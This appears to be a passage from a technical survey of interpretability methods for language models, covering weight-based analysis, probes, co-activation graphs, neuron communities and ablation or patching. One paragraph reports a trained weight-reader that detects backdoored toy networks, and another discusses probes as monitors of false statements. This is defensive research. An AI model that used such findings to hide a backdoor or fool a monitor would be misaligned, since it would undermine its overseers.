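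The method handles names of several tokens fairly well. The researchers scored heads on single-token sources, then ran the models on sources that take several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation between the scores and the heads' outputs was at most 0.05 lower than for single-token sources, and sometimes it was higher. Presumably earlier layers had already gathered the meaning of the whole name at its last token. But each entry in $M$ still links one token to one token, so the table can't represent an idiom, or a head that attends to the previous word whatever it is. The table is also less useful in the early layers, where MAPS labelled few heads. Those layers may compute things that no output token expresses.

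### Composition scores between heads

Vocabulary projection relates a component to tokens. To find out whether one head feeds another, Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score, which measures how much of what an earlier head $A$ writes falls where a later head $B$ reads:

$$\text{CS}(A, B) = \frac{\lVert W_B W_A \rVert_F}{\lVert W_B \rVert_F \, \lVert W_A \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_A$ is the earlier head's output-value matrix. $W_B$ is the later head's output-value matrix if the question is what it copies, or its query-key matrix if the question is where it attends. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms keeps a head from scoring highly just because its weights are large.

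The score is useful in toy models but less so in bigger ones. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried to predict interactions between heads with it and found the results mostly noise. They then split each matrix with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part of a head reads a single direction $v_i$ and writes a single direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Scoring one part at a time made the signal far clearer, and some heads had very high scores with just one part of another head.

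Splitting heads into parts helps because a match between two parts is hard to notice in the score for the whole heads. Two heads with 64 equally strong parts each, in a model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions (the sizes in GPT-2 small), have a composition score of about 0.036 if their directions are unrelated. If one part of the first head instead writes exactly the direction that one part of the second reads, the score for the whole heads rises only to 0.039. The two matching parts, scored by themselves, get the maximum score of 1.

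Merullo and colleagues interpret these matches as communication channels between heads, but they thought they still had to show that a channel causally affects the later head. Like any other connection, a channel may be unused, or its effect may be cancelled out.

### What a neuron reads and what it writes

A neuron's input weights and output weights are both directions in the residual stream, so comparing them takes little computation. If the cosine of the angle between them is near 1, the neuron detects a direction and adds more of it. If it is near −1, the neuron removes what it detects, and if it is near 0, the neuron writes something unrelated. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports that Gurnee and colleagues computed these cosines for GPT-2 in 2024 and found nearly all of them between −0.8 and 0.8, but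 didn't interpret them. Gurnee's group instead assigned roles from output weights. For example, they called a neuron a suppression neuron if its output lowers the scores of a particular set of tokens. Their classes covered only 1–5% of neurons.

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which read two directions instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze adapt the comparison to these. A gated neuron of the common SwiGLU type adds the following to the stream:

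$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \, (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x) \, w_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the normalised stream and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes nothing, so only the size of the cosine between gate and output matters. With 0.5 as the cutoff for "similar", there are six classes.

| Class | Cosine of input and output | Cosine of gate and output (ignoring sign) | What the neuron does in the typical case |
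|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | adds more of the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | does so only if a separate gate direction is present |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | removes the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | does so only if a separate gate direction is present |
| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | adds or removes the gate direction, depending on the input direction |
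| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | writes a direction that it doesn't read |

Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have cosines very close to 0, so a cosine of 0.5 is far beyond chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fell into one of the first five classes, and in layers 7 to 11 half did. More than 80% of that quarter were conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined showed the same broad trend, with mostly positive cosines between input and output in the early-middle layers and mostly negative ones at the end. They suggest that the earlier neurons add related facts to a concept (such as "Dublin" to "Ireland") and that the later ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

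This is still a hypothesis, since the paper leaves the ablations that would test it to future work. The trend may not hold for older designs. In GPT-2, which has no gates, the neurons that erase their own input are mostly in the earlier layers.

One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B is classified from its weights as a depletion neuron for the word "again", meaning that it weakens the word's presence in the residual stream. But when "again" is only weakly present, the neuron reinforces it. This happens because the Swish function, which resembles ReLU, dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs, and the negative value reverses the neuron's effect. Swish(−1) is about −0.27, while ReLU(−1) is 0. The weights were enough to classify the neuron, but its role on a given input also depended on where that input fell on the Swish curve.

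A cosine near 0 between a neuron's gate and input weights can also be misleading, because the two may detect the same concept in different ways. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze found several apparent examples of such neurons, including one that promotes "well" after "Oh" only when both of its readings indicate that "well" is likely. They chose these neurons for ease of interpretation, and all are in the last layers.

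### WeightLens and outlier connections

Other researchers read the connections between features instead of single neurons. (Some go further and decompose the weights themselves or train networks with fewer connections.) The features often come from a transcoder, a substitute for an MLP block that researchers train to reproduce the block's output while only a few of its many features are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which it reads with, and a decoder vector, which it writes with. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is then a product:

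$$\text{activation of earlier feature} \times (f_{\text{dec}} \cdot f_{\text{enc}})$$

The first factor changes with the text, and the second is a fixed virtual weight.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) based their WeightLens method on the second factor. Many of these weights are likely to be interference, so the researchers assume that a connection is meaningful only if it is a statistical outlier, and that such connections hold across contexts. WeightLens goes through the layers in order. For each feature, it finds tokens whose embeddings match the encoder unusually well, by at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations depending on the model. It also finds earlier features whose connections stand out by 3 standard deviations, and reuses the tokens that describe them. It then runs each candidate token through the model by itself and discards those that don't activate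 the feature.

With this last step, WeightLens no longer relies on weights alone, and it is hard to see how it could. If connection strengths followed a bell curve, about 22 of the 16,000 features in each earlier layer would pass the cutoff of 3 by chance.

A component's unusually strong connections to other features can reveal its role even when its strongest connections to tokens are misleading. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's small open models, responds to forms of the word "all". The tokens with the strongest direct connections to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are essentially random, and none of them activated it. Its role was instead clear from an outlier connection to a feature in layer 18, whose own strongest tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", that connection and the embedding of "all" were the two largest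 contributors to the layer 20 feature.

The check on single tokens can also reject words that describe a feature well. Another feature responds to Python code that draws plots, and WeightLens found a strong connection to it from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". But the later feature needs the surrounding code, so those words alone didn't activate it and the method discarded them. It kept "receptor", which does activate the feature but describes it poorly.

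Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens's descriptions of features with ones that language models had written from the texts that most activated each feature. Another language model scored both kinds. The WeightLens descriptions were generally at least as good at stating what activates a feature, but worse at covering everything that does. WeightLens could produce a validated description for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, it produced the fewest in the middle layers. The features it couldn't describe tended to depend on context, and the activity-based descriptions of those features were also poor. Both kinds of description scored low on predicting a feature's effect on the model's output.

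### Language models as readers of weights

All these methods look for a pattern that a researcher specified in advance. A more ambitious idea is to give the weights to a language model and ask what the network does. Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could do this for small networks, for example by naming the game that a network had learned to play. However, they explained in the prompt what each input channel stood for.

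In the same month, Ahmed ran a more sceptical test on another model, Claude Opus 5.5 (*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, 2026). Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, wrote out every weight as text to three decimal places, and asked Claude what images each network had learned from. Claude had no calculator or code and couldn't run the network.

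Claude correctly identified CIFAR-10, a famous benchmark with ten classes of small photographs, as the dataset for two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence. Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs, which moved the four vehicle classes to new positions without changing the network's accuracy. Claude found the vehicle group at its new positions, which shows that it was using the weights, but it assigned class names by the standard CIFAR-10 order, so all nine class pairs it interpreted were wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each array, Claude still answered CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

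Unfamiliar data produced similar errors. Claude identified three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. It also said that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had been trained on animal photographs, and it labelled one of that network's outputs "frog" because a green feature favoured it, when the output stood for trees.

Some of Claude's arithmetic was still impressive. When Ahmed stopped networks after three training updates, Claude worked out that about three had taken place. It used stored variances that start at 1 and keep nine tenths of their old value at each update, so values near $0.9^3 = 0.729$ suggest three updates. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined real local calculations with memories of well-known datasets, and found no evidence that it traced signals through the network. However, most conditions had only one run, and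 following 125,000 weights by hand may be beyond any reader. Ahmed also didn't ask Claude to calculate an output for a specific input, which would have been the most direct test.

Training a model for the task helps, but only when ordinary code does part of the computation. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the outputs of toy transformers with about 2,000. When it had to work through an MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that ignored the block's weights got 45.1%, so the language model had probably learned to ignore them too. When it did only the matrix multiplications, in five separate passes, and ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions in between, accuracy on unseen networks reached 99%. The language model could extract numbers from the weights but could not chain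 the operations together, and that chaining is what makes a network's function hard to infer.

Kabra and colleagues also trained a version to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a specific trigger in the input sets off. Weight reading is attractive here because an auditor who tests only behaviour has to guess the trigger. They trained the reader on networks with harmless abnormalities, such as dead neurons, and tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. The chance that it would rate a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one (the AUROC) was 0.93 for a standard backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds. On the standard kind in that mixture, the best simple statistic they tried scored slightly higher than the reader. On a fainter version, the statistic scored 0.45, which is worse than chance, while the reader scored 0.77.

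At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than one in twenty of the flagged networks would have one. The reader's score was lowest, at 0.74, when the trigger was at the last position and its signal could largely bypass the attention weights. Kabra and colleagues take this as a sign that the reader had learned to recognize tampering along one route through the network rather than backdoors in general.

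## Probes, co-activation graphs and network position

A component's weights show what it would do with an input, but not which inputs it receives. Researchers can find that out by recording the model's activity on a body of text.

### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They run the model on a few thousand sentences, save the activity vector $h$ at some layer for each one, and label each sentence as singular ($y = 0$) or plural ($y = 1$). A linear probe converts the vector into a probability that the subject is plural:

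$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average of $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. If its accuracy is high, a flat boundary in the space of activity separates singular sentences from plural ones. Researchers usually keep the probe this simple because a powerful one could compute the property itself, much as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did the computing they were supposed to find in the network.

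Even a perfect linear probe doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects. If a network's last layer holds two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its output is $3h_1$, a probe could recover $h_2$ every time even though changing $h_2$ would never change the output. Unused information like this can easily persist in a transformer's residual stream.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task, a check on the probe itself. Researchers give every word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 1 and "river" always 0, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned labels invented after its training, so any success comes from the probe memorizing each word's label. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is the probe's selectivity. Suppose a probe with a hidden layer scores 97% on parts of speech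 and 92% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 5, so its result is much better evidence about the model.

A selective probe can still be reading something the model ignores. To test for use, researchers can delete the property and see what changes, which Elazar and colleagues called amnesic probing in 2021. Subtracting the part of the activity that lies along $w$ leaves a vector from which the probe can't tell singular from plural:

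$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, then $w \cdot h = 4$ and $h' = (1, -1)$, so $w \cdot h' = 0$. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers train a new probe on the edited vectors, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. Then they run the rest of the model on the edited vectors.

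If the model still matches verbs to plural subjects, it wasn't relying on that information in linear form at that layer. If it now makes mistakes, the researchers need to compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. The deleted directions may also have carried something else, such as sentence length, that happened to correlate with plural subjects in the data.

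### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

A further control is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from Méloux's group, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard software, they found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

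The AI version used a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers summarized the activity by its principal components (the directions in which it varies most) and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, but about 30 out of 600 unrelated quantities would pass by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests removes the problem.

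The second result was that a probe trained on the random network also did better than guessing, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't address this. It probably happened because random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so their average over a sentence retains traces of the words. A probe can then learn that traces of "awful" go with bad reviews.

To find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from training the network, the researchers repeat the probing on $B$ copies with fresh random weights and compute

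$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ its accuracy on the $b$-th random copy. If 7 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, $\hat p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty copies are enough for a result below 0.05 to be possible.

They applied this test to the trained BERT with 1,000 review sentences and 100 random copies. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. The trained network's advantage over the random copies did rise in the later layers, so BERT may well represent sentiment there. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have suggested that every layer represents sentiment.

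Probes for parts of speech did better, but only in the middle layers, where their accuracy peaked and was higher than on the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since a word's embedding already reveals much of it. The random copies also give different words different embeddings, so the comparison shows what the trained layers add beyond what any embedding would supply.

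Besides full randomization, researchers can use several other comparisons. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could fit arbitrary labels, and partially trained copies of the network show when a property appears during training. Researchers can also apply a random rotation to a layer's activity. An unrestricted linear probe would do equally well afterwards, because its weights can rotate to match, but a claim about what a particular neuron represents should no longer hold.

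### Measuring a graph

A probe tests for a property that someone has thought of in advance. To look for structure they haven't named, researchers can treat components as nodes, connect those whose activity goes together, and study the resulting graph with statistics from network science. The simplest of these is degree. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the degree of $i$ is

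$$k_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$$

and a node with an unusually high degree is a hub.

Modularity measures whether the edges fall inside groups of nodes more often than the nodes' degrees alone would produce:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{ij} \left( A_{ij} - \gamma \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right) \delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges, $c_i$ is node $i$'s group, and $\delta$ is 1 for two nodes in the same group and 0 otherwise. The resolution $\gamma$ is normally 1, and raising it favours smaller groups.

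Take six nodes, $a$ to $f$, connected as two triangles, $abc$ and $def$, with a seventh edge from $c$ to $d$. Nodes $c$ and $d$ have degree 3 and the others have degree 2. If the triangles are the groups, each contains 3 of the 7 edges, and its degrees add up to 7 of the total of 14, so

$$Q = 2 \times \left[ \frac{3}{7} - \left( \frac{7}{14} \right)^2 \right] \approx 0.36$$

Putting all six nodes in one group gives 0, and separating $a, b, d$ from $c, e, f$ gives −0.21.

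A positive $Q$ is weak evidence on its own. Six nodes in a ring have the same position, yet cutting the ring into two arcs of three gives a $Q$ of 0.17. Researchers therefore compare the graph with a null model, usually random graphs in which every node keeps its degree. There are 54 ways to connect the six nodes of the example with the same degrees. Six of them consist of two triangles joined by an edge, like the example, and reach 0.36, while no other arrangement exceeds 0.20. One random graph in nine is therefore as modular as the example, which isn't rare enough to rule out chance.

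Hubs need the same treatment. A network has a rich club if its hubs connect to each other more than chance would predict. Let $\Phi(k)$ be the share of possible edges that exist among nodes with a degree above $k$. The rich-club ratio compares this with its average in the null model:

$$\Phi_{\text{norm}}(k) = \frac{\Phi(k)}{\Phi_{\text{rand}}(k)}$$

In the example, $c$ and $d$ are the only nodes with a degree above 2, and an edge joins them, so $\Phi(2) = 1$. But an edge also joins them in 42 of the 54 random graphs, so $\Phi_{\text{rand}}(2)$ is 0.78 and the ratio is only 1.29.

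*A Path Already Walked*, a proposal for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that such statistics mean little for transformers until a study has declared how it built its graph. The declaration should cover:

- which components are the nodes;
- how signed or directed effects become edges;
- which prompts define the graph;
- which null model supplies the comparison;
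- what behaviour the graph is supposed to predict.

Otherwise, according to the proposal, claims about modules or rich clubs "mainly report preprocessing choices". Each item can change the result. For instance, correlations are often negative, and taking their absolute values will produce different hubs from discarding the negative ones. The null model should also preserve the order of the layers, or a graph may appear modular only because a transformer has layers. Basing edges on raw weights is also a problem because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its degree but not what the network computes.

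### Graph probing

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) combined graphs with probes. Their nodes are the coordinates of a layer's hidden state, which they call neurons (GPT-2 has 768 per layer). They built a separate graph for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens by computing the correlation between every pair of coordinates across the tokens. They trained probes on about 8,000 graphs per model to predict the model's perplexity on the text, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that follow. They also tried to predict the year of an artwork and the location of a place from texts about them.

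The table gives the results for probes with one hidden layer, tested on texts held out from training. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a probe accounts for.

| Model | Perplexity, from activity | Perplexity, from graph | Year, from activity | Year, from graph | Location, from activity | Location, from graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
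| Pythia-160M | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the graph contains far more information about performance than activity does. But the graph also gave the probe hundreds of times as many numbers, because GPT-2's 768 coordinates form about 295,000 pairs. Keeping only 1% of the edges still gave an $R^2$ above 0.6 for perplexity, but 1% of those pairs is nearly 3,000 numbers. The correlations also reflect which words a text repeats and what kind of text it is, so a probe on randomly initialized copies of the same models would help to show how much of the result depends on what the models learned.

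The researchers also tested whether graph probes could detect false statements, which matters for safety. They paired each of the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark with its true and false answers to make 5,918 examples, and trained the probes on 80% of them. On the rest, the graph probes were up to 9.73% more accurate than methods based on activity, in three models with at most half a billion weights.

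The models were reading answers that the benchmark supplied, so the probe learned to recognize false text, which is different from detecting when a model makes something up and far from detecting deception. Each question also has about seven answers. Unless the train-test split kept these together, the probe was tested on questions that were also in its training data, and its accuracy on new questions could be lower. Using such a probe as a monitor would also require separate rates for missed falsehoods and false alarms, which a single accuracy figure combines.

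### Networks, modules and communities

Predicting perplexity from a whole graph doesn't assign a role to any part of it. Three other groups of researchers tried to divide models into functional parts.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed independent component analysis from brain imaging. The method treats recorded signals as mixtures of a few statistically independent sources and tries to recover those sources, like separating voices recorded by several microphones in a room. The neurons that contribute strongly to one source form a functional network. The researchers applied the method to the outputs of MLP blocks in three models. They extracted 10 template networks from 100 texts of each of four kinds (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code), then analysed another 100 texts of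 each kind one at a time to see whether the templates recurred.

Liu and colleagues counted two networks as a match when the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the distinct neurons in the two. Two networks of 100 neurons each would need to share at least 34. The paper's tables contain 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that 10 networks per text are too few to capture them. The method may instead find stable networks mainly in small models, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

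Liu and colleagues tested their networks by ablation. They report that masking certain key networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired the models. They could also match the original performance while keeping less than a tenth of the neurons in the MLP layers. This is evidence that the networks contain important neurons, but general damage to a model doesn't show what each network does.

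Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted neurons and texts at the same time. Every neuron and every text goes into exactly one of $K$ modules, and an algorithm moves them around one by one to maximize

$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \times B$$

where $\xi$ is the average strength of activity between neurons and texts in the same module, and $B$ is a balance score that penalizes very small modules. With five modules in Qwen2.5-3B, the algorithm reached a score of 56.9, compared with 34.6 for the best of five standard clustering methods. With ten modules, the scores were 20.8 and 12.9.

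The comparison mostly shows that the algorithm is good at maximizing its own objective, which the standard methods weren't designed to do. Yu and colleagues also score the modules on how much they reveal about the texts, but both measures are based on activity, so neither replaces an ablation. A module of neurons that respond to mathematical texts could contain the neurons that do the calculations, or only neurons that detect equations. Forcing every neuron into one module also guarantees that the algorithm will report separate modules, whether or not the model has them. The researchers present the one-module rule as a simplification that identifies each neuron's primary function.

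The most thorough test of such groups is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). It studied Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each MLP neuron by its estimated influence on the next token:

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activity and $\hat y$ is the token that the model thinks likeliest. An edge joins two neurons if both are among the five most influential in their layers on the same prompts unusually often.

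Co-activation counts have to be compared with chance because two neurons that are each influential on 1% of ten million prompts would be influential together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,300 would be more than nine standard deviations above that. The study keeps edges whose counts exceed chance by at least eight standard deviations, then divides the graph into communities at six resolutions.

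Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on about ten million new prompts. They measured how far an intervention changed the model's predicted probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. A community passed on a prompt if three things were true of the layers under test:

- removing the community's neurons produced a divergence of at least 0.7;
- removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers did so too;
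- removing everything except the community and a few neurons that are influential almost everywhere produced a divergence of at most 0.2.

On 10.3% of the new prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer. On 3.3%, a single community passed across at least twelve layers at once. The rest of the model was intact during these tests, so a pass explains only what the tested layers contribute to a prediction.

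Shuffled communities, in which each neuron was replaced by another from the same layer, passed the test on about 3% of prompts. Random groups can pass this often because there are thousands of communities, each tested on many combinations of layers, and the shuffled groups still consist of influential neurons. Real communities passed more than three times as often, so it matters which neurons are grouped together.

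### From position to role

In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues replaced the influence score with measures of activity alone. Communities of neurons that were active together passed on 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the original method and 2.9% for the shuffled communities. The comparison with shuffling is slightly unfair to co-activation, because the shuffled communities were still made up of neurons chosen for their influence. Even so, co-activation did poorly as a guide to function. Most of the method's success depended on gradients, which estimate what would happen if a neuron's activity changed.

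With that information, community membership can be a good guide to what a group of neurons does. One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed, 99.7% ended in "an". The researchers then took 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random ones usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only the six neurons and four generally influential ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

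The role belongs to the group rather than to any single neuron, though. On 100 prompts where the community passed, the researchers removed every possible combination of its six neurons. Removing any one neuron, even the strongest, which could perform most of the role alone, left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing three particular neurons raised it to 2.20. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both communities passed the same tests, so membership in such a community doesn't show whether the model can do without a given neuron.

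Hubs are the other obvious case where position is a clue to role. Zheng and colleagues averaged their correlation graphs over many texts and picked the 50 coordinates of highest degree in each of two Qwen2.5 models. Nearly 40 of them were hubs on every text. The researchers then set 1% of a middle layer's coordinates to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Removing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while removing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest of five models and 69.8% in the largest. In all five, removing the hubs lowered accuracy more than removing the most active coordinates did.

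Degree therefore predicted importance very well. Zeroing the 10% of coordinates with the lowest degree also reduced a 1.5-billion-weight model's performance by only 2.86%. But the hub experiment provides almost no evidence about what the hubs do. If the losses are relative, a model that scored 80% before losing its hubs would score about 24% afterward, which is close to chance on questions with four options. Such a model has probably lost far more than its knowledge of exam subjects. One possible explanation is that the hubs influence the normalization step, so removing them disturbs everything downstream. Testing whether the hubs have specific functions would require tasks that the model can still do without them.

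Zheng and colleagues looked for specialized coordinates by fixing individual ones at several values and counting which exam answers changed. Fixing coordinate 894 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in the social sciences. They describe the finding as preliminary. A search through hundreds of coordinates will turn up some large ratios by chance, so this one needs to be confirmed on questions not used in the search. Here too, the evidence for a role came from the intervention, not from the coordinate's place in the graph.

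No one yet knows whether more elaborate measures of position predict anything. Zheng and colleagues say they haven't yet identified modularity or similar properties in their graphs. *A Path Already Walked* lists eight testable claims, each with a result that would count against it. One is that high-degree components connect to each other more than they would in a degree-preserving null model, and overlap with the components that matter most for behaviour. This claim fails if the rich-club ratio is 1 or less, or if the overlap is no better than chance on held-out tests. Another is that communities match independently labelled functions, such as copying or refusal.

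*A Path Already Walked* suggests a first study with attention heads as nodes and the effects of activation patching as edges. Researchers would fix the graph's density before computing its statistics. Those statistics would have to predict patching results on held-out prompts better than a simple count of components does. The paper reports no transformer experiments of its own.

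## Removing or replacing components

Weights, probes and graphs suggest what a component might do. To find out what it contributes, researchers change its output and rerun the model. The result depends on what they replace the output with.

### Four kinds of ablation

Suppose a component outputs 4, 4 and 10 on three prompts. For simplicity, suppose the model's error on each prompt is the distance between the component's normal output and its replacement. The average error then depends heavily on the kind of ablation.

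| Ablation | The output becomes | Question it answers | Average error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the model do if the component adds nothing? | 6.0 |
| Mean | its average over many inputs | How much does the model rely on the way this output varies? | 2.7 |
| Resampling | its value on another input | What happens if the component carries information about the wrong input? | 4.0 |
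| Optimal | the constant that minimizes the model's error | How well could the model do if this output never varied? | 2.0 |

The component looks three times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. Zero ablation removes both the component's variation and a constant of at least 4 that the rest of the model relies on. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, but it uses the average, 6, which this component never produces. Resampling uses only values the component really produces, but these can pass misleading information to the rest of the model. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in 2024, separates the loss of variation from these side effects, but researchers have to search for the best constant.

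The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always change the conclusion. When Li and Subramani repeated their circuit tests with mean ablation, the accuracy drops for heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 with those under zero ablation. For circuits of neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80, depending on how they had selected the neurons.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activity is $a$ on the statement the model is reading and $a'$ on its partner, replacing that activity with $v$ gives a dose of

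$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two statements, and −1 replaces it with its value on the other statement. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero while the model reads the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. For a second neuron, with activities of 3 and −3, setting it to zero gives a dose of 0. If researchers zero both neurons and compare the damage, the result partly reflects the difference in dose.

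### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching is resampling with a carefully chosen partner prompt. It takes three forward passes:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save every component's activity.
2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is" and record the output.
3. Run the Italy prompt again, but replace one component's activity with its saved value from the France prompt and let everything after it recompute.

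Researchers compare the runs on a metric such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If the metric is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and −1 in the third, the component has restored 3 of the 8 points. Researchers can reuse the first two runs for every component but must repeat the third for each one.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting activity from the Italy prompt into the France run. This tests whether the answer "Paris" depends on the component, while patching from France into Italy tests whether the component can bring "Paris" back.

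Attribution patching replaces the third run with an estimate. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of the component's activity, and let the patch change $a$ by $\delta$. For a small change,

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

where $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient of the metric. A single backward pass gives this gradient for every component at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass score the whole model.

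The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from $a$ to $a + \delta$. If $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 2, the true effect is 4. But the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope at several points along the way. In the example, the slopes at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 average 1.5, which gives an estimate of 3, and more points would bring it closer to 4. Li and Subramani use a version called EAP-IG, which moves the whole prompt's embeddings in $m = 5$ steps from the corrupted prompt, $z'$, towards the clean one, $z$:

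$$\text{score} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \nabla_a M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activity on the clean and corrupted prompts. All components share the same five points, so the method takes little compute. But the other components' activity also changes between those points, so the score no longer isolates one component's effect.

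### When the approximation fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where the error comes from. They expand the true effect one term further:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. In the $a^2$ example, the extra term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, which makes the estimate exact.

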